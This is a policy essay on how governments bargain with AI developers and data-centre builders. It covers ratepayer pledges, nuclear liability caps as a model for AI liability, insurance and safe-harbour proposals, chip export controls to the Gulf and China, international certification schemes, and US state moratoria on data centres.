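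The pledge itself gave the companies no permits or legal protection. They may have hoped it would earn them goodwill, which they needed. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* cites a February 2026 poll in which 70% of Wisconsin voters thought the costs of new data centres outweighed the benefits, up from 55% six months earlier.

Nobody can enforce the pledge directly. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page answers this criticism by noting that more than 300 organisations, including utilities, now support the pledge and that state governors have joined. But AARP, which represents older Americans, points out that a governor's signature cannot change an electricity rate. The protections generally become binding only through a state law, an approved rate, a contract or a utility regulator's order.

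Some regulators had acted before the pledge existed. In October 2025 Kentucky approved a special rate for data centres of 15 megawatts or more that buy power from one of its cooperatives. Each project needs a contract approved by the regulator, and those above 250 megawatts also need a dedicated power supply plan. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* reports that 25 utilities have adopted or proposed rates similar to those the pledge describes. Texas, Pennsylvania and Ireland have also been writing conditions into their rules. The special rates, rather than the pledge, protect households, though the pledge may make it harder for companies to oppose such rates.

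Congress has considered a weaker version. In July 2026 a House committee voted 52–0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of serving them. In the Cato Institute's *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says*, energy expert Travis Fisher objected that regulators could consider the standard and then reject it.

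### How the nuclear industry got its liability cap

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a government limiting liability in return for compulsory insurance. In the 1950s insurers would provide at most $60 million of cover for a nuclear plant, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the companies to buy all the private cover available. The federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the Act capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

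In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's layer of accident coverage with one that the industry pays for. If an accident uses up the plant's insurance, the owner of every large American reactor must contribute. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures.

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for each site | $60 million | $500 million |
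| Second layer | $500 million from the federal government | Up to $15.8 billion from the owners of 95 reactors |
| Limit on liability for an accident | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, enforces the insurance requirements. The public therefore has an assured source of compensation, though payment may be slow. Each owner would pay at most $165.9 million per reactor, in instalments of up to $24.7 million a year, so the full amount could take more than six years to arrive. No accident has yet reached this second layer of cover. The largest payments so far, about $71 million, followed the Three Mile Island accident.

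Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid the rest.

The cap could also make reactor owners less careful, and sharing the second layer makes this worse, because the owner of the reactor that fails contributes no more per reactor than any other owner. In a $90 billion accident, that contribution of $165.9 million is about 0.2% of the harm, so an owner would save very little in damages by paying for an extra safety system that prevented the accident.

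Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and the NRC can shut down an unsafe plant. Because owners share the cost of an accident, they also have some reason to check on each other, and after Three Mile Island they set up an industry body that inspects every plant. A cap on AI liability would be riskier, since no American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. The pool for victims would also be smaller. If five leading developers each had to contribute $1 billion after a disaster, it would total $5 billion.

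A temporary cap for AI might also last longer than intended, as this one has. Congress gave the scheme ten years to help a new industry get started, but has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024. New reactors can now receive the protection until the end of 2065, and the industry still says it cannot build without it.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes almost the opposite of Price-Anderson. Because a disaster could cost more than any company can pay, he would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

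Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500,000 a year from the accident and $10 million a year from the catastrophe. If the developer expects to pay only for the accident, it will not spend $4 million a year to fix the flaw. But if a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the developer's expected costs rise by $10 million a year, which is more than the cost of the fix.

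Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that they could pay such awards. An insurer has its own money at stake and can charge more for a model that looks dangerous, or refuse to cover it. In return, a developer could release a model without waiting for a regulator to approve it, as long as it could find an insurer.

The scheme works only if small accidents come before large ones. If a model's first accident were a catastrophe, a court would never get the chance to award punitive damages. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are twenty times the compensation. Insurers might not be much better than courts at judging unprecedented risks, but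 unlike courts they would lose money if they were wrong.

### Private regulators and safe harbours

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another use of private companies. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious injuries, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and faster ways to keep AI safe, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

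Private regulation could suit AI prescribing, because injuries are common enough for the government to tell a good regulator from a bad one. It is much less suitable for preventing catastrophes. A private regulator that raised the yearly chance of disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would probably look competent for decades, and its clients would like its low prices. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and could take their business to a more generous agency.

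Dean Ball's proposal for private inspectors is a version of this idea, in which developers that sign up get a safe harbour. A similar California bill of 2025, SB 813, would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate that year.

Other bills would require less in return. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield a developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product and a client is harmed. To qualify, the developer would have to publish how it tested the model, what the model's limits are and how the model is meant to behave. The shield would not cover fraud or recklessness. The Senate did not vote on the bill in 2025, and the bill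 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, offered much more protection. Developers of the most advanced models would not have been liable even for disasters that killed 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It had not become law when the legislature's spring session ended.

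Texas enacted a narrow safe harbour in 2025. A company accused of breaking the state's new AI law can defend itself by showing that it found the problem through its own testing or substantially followed a recognised federal framework for managing AI risks. This protects it from the state attorney general under that law but does not affect injured people's ordinary right to sue.

Disclosure alone is too little to require in return for immunity. In the earlier prescribing example, another $5 million of engineering would have cut the machine's injuries from 40 a year to 12. A developer protected by the RISE Act could publish the figure of 40, skip the engineering and owe the patients nothing. Clinics might demand the safer machine, but only if they expected to pay for the injuries themselves, and a doctor who had used the machine carefully would usually owe nothing. A safe harbour that set a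 maximum injury rate or required insurance for patients would be much easier to defend.

### How hard a bargain can a government drive?

A government can demand conditions from a developer only up to the value of the advantage it offers over the next best site. Suppose Northland can approve a data centre in six months and Southland needs eighteen. Northland can then demand conditions up to the value the developer places on getting approval a year sooner. If Southland cuts its wait to six months and imposes no conditions, Northland loses that power, unless it has something else to offer.

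The European proposal would offer data centres a 180-day limit on approval in return for using carbon-free power. That would be a huge improvement for Europe, but it might only bring European sites closer to the speed of American ones, which would give companies little reason to accept the condition. The Centre for Future Generations notes that xAI got its Memphis data centre running in about four months, partly by taking over an old factory that already had most of its permits. European governments have more leverage over companies that want to handle health records or defence work, because customers in those fields may insist on a data centre in Europe.

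Offering land alone gives the American government little leverage over developers, since they can usually buy a private site. It has more leverage through its influence over who gets equipment and chips. IFP reported that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030, so an official order moving a developer up the queue could save it years, which no county or country with looser rules could offer. Export controls on chips also make it harder for a developer to avoid American conditions by building in the Gulf.

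So far, developers have been willing to accept financial conditions. The companies behind the Paducah project agreed to bring their own power and pay for everything. Nobody knows whether they would also have accepted Biden's terms on testing and clean power, because Trump withdrew those terms before any developer had to decide. He did so in the name of winning the AI race, although no rival site had offered developers easier terms.

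Companies also accept a condition more easily when their competitors face it too. If only Google had to pay for new power plants, Amazon could undercut its prices. Seven companies could sign the pledge together without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the other six.

### Keeping the conditions after construction

A developer has the most reason to agree to conditions before it gets its permit. Afterwards the government can threaten to close the site, but it may be reluctant to lose the jobs and compute. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the engineering company Amentum is negotiating to build a one-gigawatt data centre that would start on gas and later switch to nuclear power, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. If the reactors are late or too expensive, the government will have to choose between letting the data centre keep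 running on gas and shutting it down. It could avoid that choice by writing a penalty into the lease now.

Conditions are more likely to last when the company has to meet them before it gets paid. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn almost $3 billion in tax credits for a factory that was supposed to employ 13,000 people. Foxconn built far less than planned. Because the credits depended on jobs and investment, the state paid out little, and in 2021 it cut the offer to $80 million. Local governments were more exposed because they had borrowed heavily to prepare the site. Microsoft has since built a data centre on part of the land.

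Electricity conditions can work the same way. A utility can demand a deposit before it builds a substation, then bill the developer for a minimum amount of power each month. Latitude Media's *Big tech pledged to pay for their power* describes Pennsylvania's model rate as setting an 80% minimum for 15 years. If the developer leaves early, the utility keeps the deposit. Enforcing these terms requires a meter and a contract, and does not depend on who is president.

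Security and model testing are harder to enforce because the developer keeps changing what it runs. A data centre that passed an inspection in March could be training a much more dangerous model by September. Inspectors would need to return regularly, and the government would need a penalty it was willing to use. One option is to release power in stages, so that a developer with one gigawatt running must pass another inspection before it gets the second. Utah uses a similar approach for AI prescribing, loosening oversight as the system builds up a record of use. Large data centres usually grow in stages, so the government would have leverage for years after the first building opened.

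## The case for common minimum rules

A government that insists on strict terms alone loses its leverage as soon as a rival offers the same speed on easier terms. Supporters of common minimum rules want to stop rivals from offering those easier terms. Northland and Southland both loosened their rules and did badly. Each would have done worse by staying strict alone, but both would have been better off if neither had loosened its rules. Each could still gain by breaking an agreement to stay strict, so a shared minimum lasts only if a country that breaks it loses more than it gains.

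Inside one country, the national legislature can impose a minimum through floor preemption, which overrides only regional laws that are weaker than the minimum. Between nations, a country that controls the supply of AI chips can refuse to sell them to data centres that break the rules, and countries with large markets can refuse to buy from places with weak rules. Governments can also sign an agreement and check each other's compliance.

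Revesz's exception for harm that crosses borders is a good guide to which rules a common minimum needs to cover. Noise from a data centre in Abu Dhabi does not affect people in Virginia, so the two governments have no need to agree on noise limits. But someone who steals a powerful model in Abu Dhabi could use it to do harm in Virginia. The best candidates for the minimum are therefore security against theft, testing before release, and compensation for victims in other countries.

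### Chips for the Gulf

American export law covers goods shipped from the United States and chips that Taiwanese factories make with American technology. It continues to apply after the sale, so an owner may need permission to resell the chips or move them abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and can attach conditions. Owners replace AI chips every few years, so a data centre that breaks its conditions risks losing the next delivery.

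The United Arab Emirates, Shulman's example of a likely haven, had money, land and energy but depended on the United States for advanced chips. In 2025 it reached a preliminary deal to import hundreds of thousands of them, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Nvidia announced a similar plan for Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The first licences covered far fewer chips than promised. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain won approval for 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in November 2025, less than a tenth of the 400,000 it expected to need over four years.

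| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in May 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips; a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over five years; up to 500 megawatts |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025; no licences needed by approved companies from July 2026 | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain in November 2025 |
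| Delivered | First batch by May 2026, with the campus's first 200 megawatts still to come | First shipment around the end of 2025; Nvidia and AMD systems running by September 2026 |

The Emirates had to give security assurances and create a "Regulated Technology Environment" for the chips under joint oversight with the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). The Emirati ambassador said his country was "all in on American tech". The Emirates has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade.

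On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, OpenAI and Microsoft, obtain AI chips in the Emirates without a licence. Freifeld reports that the department cited the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments. The decision added the Emirates to a group of favoured countries, and it is the only member outside the multilateral export control agreements. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company, and pointed to reports of sensitive technology reaching China.

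Chip controls gave the United States a say over data centres thousands of miles away, but it used that influence mainly to secure an ally, attract investment and keep the chips away from China. None of the department's stated reasons for the July change concerned how developers in Abu Dhabi test their models. The change also removed American officials' regular opportunity to make further demands. They could bring licences back, but several of America's largest technology companies would be among those opposing the move.

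Saudi Arabia still depends more on individual approvals. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips. About 21,000 of them would arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest and still needed final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### A worldwide rule that never took effect

The United States came closest to a worldwide minimum in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that the rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, on terms that depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer accepted. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it was abandoning the rule and would not enforce it, but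 the Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally remove it until November 2026. In the meantime, American officials negotiated terms with one country at a time.

The rule put some NATO members, including Poland, below the most trusted group and limited how many chips they could buy, which gave them more reason to look for other suppliers. Still, it would have served the purpose of a common minimum, because a buyer in one country could have known roughly what the United States would ask of a buyer in another.

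In December 2025 the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are older than the Blackwell range, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is about 25 times the number of chips in Humain's first licence, although each chip is less powerful. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Even so, offering chips to its main rival will make it harder for the United States to persuade smaller countries that they must earn access to them.

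### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips they could not buy. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

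On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule that requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre if it will give a company based in China, or in one of 21 other listed countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies worldwide, and data centres that share work count as one. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or 12 million units on a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes.

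A limit of 750 H100 chips is low enough to obstruct very large training runs. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need about a century to perform 10^27 operations, the scale at which Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could enforce limits. Smaller jobs are harder to stop, because a Chinese company might rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centres and use them to serve customers or run separate experiments.

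The rule also applies to chips already in place. An operator that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence, and operators already doing so have 90 days to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that an operator cannot avoid the rule by training a model itself and then supplying it to such a company. Chip sellers must ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

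The United States has in effect ordered data centres around the world to check their customers, but its authority to do so is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, and that it had asked Congress for a law on remote access. BIS now holds that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, which will surprise operators who relied on the earlier advice.

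Enforcement has been poor too. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, but the department did not put it on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Nvidia's B300 chips, among its most advanced, were also found in a data centre that China Telecom used, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

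### Certifying countries

Chip controls depend on one country's decisions and one industry's supply chain. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would agree minimum standards for how governments oversee AI, then examine each country's laws and regulators and certify those that met them. It would leave national governments to inspect companies. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified ones if AI formed part of the supply chain, and could also ban chip exports to them. A country might have to apply both bans to keep its own certificate, so countries that stayed out would lose more trade with each new member.

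Aviation already has common minimum rules. A UN agency sets safety standards, and the United States checks whether other governments enforce them on their own airlines. If a government fails the check, its airlines cannot add routes to America. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and stepped up investigations and prosecutions to get off it. Critics still call Dubai a refuge for dirty money, so a government may improve its procedures more than its results. But the Emirates, which supposedly wants to be a haven, did change its rules to protect its access to foreign markets.

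In the Northland game, loosening always brings a net gain of 2 units. If outside buyers imposed a trade penalty of 3 units on any jurisdiction with loose rules, both Northland and Southland would do better by staying strict. Suppose instead they are each other's only customers, and each applies the penalty only while its own rules are strict. Northland would then stay strict if Southland did, but would loosen if Southland loosened. It is stable for both to be strict or for both to be loose, so a certification scheme needs enough large markets at the start.

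The import ban would be easiest to enforce on AI services. Officials can find out where a company trained the chatbot it sells, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. As AI spreads, a ban on "goods made with AI" could cover nearly all goods, which would start a trade war. A workable ban would probably cover only models, cloud computing and a few products such as medical software. Even so, certification could reach further than the Brussels effect, because a country would have to regulate how its developers train and secure their models as well as what they sell abroad.

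Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal. This makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it leaves unaddressed the motive that Shulman considers the strongest. A state could earn a certificate for its hospital AI and chatbots while its army rapidly developed AI with few limits.

No such organisation exists yet, but the November chip rule contains a small American version of the idea. In it, the Commerce Department said it might impose import restrictions if a country tolerated evasion.

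### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Governments have made more progress on declarations. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* reports that Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but neither Britain nor Japan signed.

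The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts test their models and create ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

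The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The Call also sets no common limit on risk. It commits signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so a country with weak standards can keep them and still comply. Its three commitments, on evaluation, accountability and information sharing, would not stop governments from competing over data centre permits.

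Rival companies did sign the same text, which is still useful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked in June for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). But as with the pledge on household bills, companies can accept such terms more easily when their competitors do too, so the absence of Google and Meta is a serious weakness.

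A larger group had gone further in September. Twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and the Emirates, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. That week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

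On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at a summit in Barbados for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (HeadTopics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). He was due to leave office at the end of the year, so his successor would have to pursue the framework. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither can compel countries to act.

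On 16 November the United States joined the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). American officials may therefore find common rules against theft easier to accept than common rules on testing, though rules against theft could help to build the inspections that testing rules would need.

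### What inspectors could check

Parties to an agreement on compute would need to know how many advanced chips there are, where they are, and something about who uses them and for what. Sales records are a starting point because so few companies make the chips. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and are visible from space. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

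Timing a chip's replies can also help to verify its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify their chips' locations.

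Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is being used for from its location alone, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend films. Governments are also unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their companies' code. An agreement might therefore require data centres to keep records of large training runs, which inspectors could compare with electricity use.

Liability rules are harder to compare because their effect depends on the courts as well as the statutes. Suppose two countries pass identical laws on AI prescribing. In one, half of injured patients win compensation, averaging $500,000. In the other, courts are slow and lawyers expensive, so only a tenth win, and they receive an average of $100,000. A developer expects to pay $250,000 per injury in the first country and $10,000 in the second. Weak courts, like lax enforcement of pollution and labour rules, can make a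 country more attractive to developers without any change in the law.

Even EU countries, which share a parliament and a court, struggle to agree on liability law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue, then withdrew it (Lagodinsky and Vogelezang, 2026, *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*). The EU did agree on a separate directive that treats software as a product, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

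Oil shipping offers a way around the problem. Ships can register in whichever country has the easiest rules, much as AI developers might move to a haven. Under a 1969 convention on oil pollution, the owner of a large tanker is strictly liable for spills, up to a limit, and must carry insurance. Member countries must ensure that tankers entering their ports are insured, wherever the ships are registered. A port official can check an insurance certificate much more easily than judge the quality of a foreign court. Governments could similarly require proof of insurance before a foreign developer sold a prescribing system to their hospitals. But they would first have to decide how much cover to require and who should carry it. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) reports that business leaders at a Reuters conference in December 2026 could not agree on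 who should pay even for AI-assisted hacking.

### Do export controls make the race worse?

Some critics object that restricting access to advanced chips, the main tool for enforcing a minimum, also makes agreement less likely. If the United States cuts China off from these chips, Chinese leaders have reason to believe that it wants to keep China permanently weaker. They will spend more on their own chips and trust American proposals less. Companies that smuggle chips or rent them secretly also become harder to monitor, and in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

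Even allies respond to US restrictions by promising more support for their own AI. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. President Emmanuel Macron of France called this "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, KSAT reported. Years of export controls will probably have a stronger effect on China than this brief loss of access had on France.

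Supporters of controls can reply that China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before the United States restricted sales in 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. Lifting the controls would probably not end that effort and would leave the United States with less to offer in a negotiation. Controls also slow China while the two sides work out how to verify an agreement.

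This reply is convincing only if China can get something by cooperating. The November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot escape it by testing its models more carefully. Under a common minimum, chips would have to be available to any country that met the standard, including China. The United States could have tried this in the H200 decision by offering the chips for data centres that accepted inspections, but Trump asked for a quarter of the sales revenue instead. Nobody knows whether China would have accepted inspections, and such an offer will be worth less to China as its own chips improve.

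## Have governments loosened the rules on building data centres?

Since 2025, the US federal government has loosened its rules on data centre construction, while a growing number of states, counties and towns have halted projects or made them more expensive. Texas is the hardest case to reconcile with the prediction. It had attracted more planned data centres than any other state, partly through light regulation, but in August 2026 it stopped connecting large ones to its grid.

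### Faster federal permits

President Trump's permitting order of July 2025, number 14318, replaced Biden's terms for federal land. It also directs federal agencies to exempt more construction of large data centres from detailed environmental review, and to presume that a project needs no such review if federal money covers less than half its cost. Qualifying projects can get a public timetable for their federal permits, so anyone can see when an agency is late. The order directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its rules on air, water and contaminated land.

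The order changes little for many projects. Even before it, a company building a 300-megawatt data centre on private farmland with its own money usually needed no federal environmental review. Such a company still needs local and state permits and a grid connection. The order helps most when a project uses federal land, takes federal money or fills a wetland.

A 2026 EPA proposal could affect more sites. A developer generally cannot start building a major new source of air pollution until it has a permit. The agency proposed letting developers build the parts of a site that emit nothing while they wait. If a permit for gas turbines takes 12 months and the server hall takes 18 months to build, starting the hall during the wait would cut the total from 30 months to 18. The turbines would still have to meet the same pollution limits, but an official who thought them too dirty would have to refuse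 a permit to a developer that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the server hall.

### West Virginia, Britain and India

Some states have loosened the rules by taking power away from local governments. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that bars counties and towns from limiting data centres "in any way". The legislature defended the law by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. However, West Virginia's immediate rivals for these projects were other American states. As passed, the law also gave the host county only about 30% of the property tax from a large data centre, even though the county could bear all of the noise.

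Other states have set deadlines for local permits or restricted the grounds for refusing them, and 38 offer data centres tax breaks. Some local governments support data centres without state pressure. In Utah, the Box Elder County commission voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data centre project despite protests, citing national security as well as the economy. But The Regulatory Review also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data centre development in 2025, which helps explain why state governments wanted to overrule local ones.

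Abroad, Britain has created "AI Growth Zones", where developers get help with planning permission and grid connections. It has also promised cheaper electricity to data centres in Scottish and northern English zones, where the grid has more spare power. In May 2025 ministers approved a data centre in Hertfordshire that the local council had refused. India has competed through tax, as Revesz would expect. Its 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres.

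### The first statewide halts

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centre construction in April 2026. It would have imposed an 18-month freeze on approvals for any site using more than 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying it would disrupt jobs tied to a project already underway, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the project, which was in the town of Jay.

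Maine's legislators failed to override Governor Mills's veto of the moratorium, but the state still tightened its rules. McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm, notes that Mills then signed a bill barring data centres from the state's business tax incentives and set up a council to plan a longer-term policy. A single project with identifiable jobs was enough to defeat the moratorium, but it did not persuade the governor that Maine should compete for more projects.

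New York went further on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year halt on construction of data centres using 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental department stopped issuing new discretionary permits for them while it wrote standards. The legislature had passed a one-year halt the month before, with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

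Size limits also encourage developers to divide their projects. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted very large data centres to two locations. CNA (2026) reports that Microsoft won approval in January 2026 for a project elsewhere by splitting it into three towers, each below the size limit. To prevent this, a regulator has to count neighbouring buildings with the same owner as one site.

### Why Texas stopped connecting data centres

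Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025, when Google announced a $40 billion investment in the state. Developers liked its cheap land and energy, tax breaks and light regulation. Some local officials thought the regulation was too light, and in May 2026 Hill County, outside Dallas, approved a one-year halt on new data centres. An official there said developers had found "a sweet spot in a state that has limited regulations", according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

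Texas tightened one rule while it was trying to attract developers. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that legislators passed a 2025 law letting the grid operator cut power to data centres in an emergency. They were responding to a winter storm in 2021 that left millions of people without electricity and killed more than 200, while industrial sites stayed online. State officials had since forecast that demand on the grid could double in six years.

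By August 2026 the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had requests for 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the highest demand it had ever met. About 90% came from data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit all data centres seeking a connection before any more went ahead. Abbott (2026) wrote that the audit was necessary because some had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. His spokesman said the response rate was below 10%, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

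The 474 gigawatts was far more than developers would build, since they often apply in several places for one project. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top category and excluded 373 others, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first group study. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports these figures and quotes the utility regulator's chairman as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

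Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* argues that the pause was unnecessary because ERCOT had already decided to require deposits, equipment orders and proof of control over the land, which would have removed many unserious requests. But the state would not have learned from those requirements how much water the remaining projects needed or which tax breaks they received.

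### Exemptions and enforcement

The pause on grid approvals covered data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. According to ERCOT (2026), 17 of these sites, with a combined peak demand of 6.6 gigawatts, were waiting only for permission to switch on. Sites between 25 and 75 megawatts had to answer questions but could still connect. In April, 157 of these smaller sites were in the queue, totalling almost 8.8 gigawatts, more than the 17 larger sites waiting only for permission.

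State regulators also had less authority than the governor's order suggested. In August they told legislators that they had no explicit power over noise, water sourcing and other effects on communities, and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which cover air pollution and stormwater from building sites. In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The environmental regulator then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

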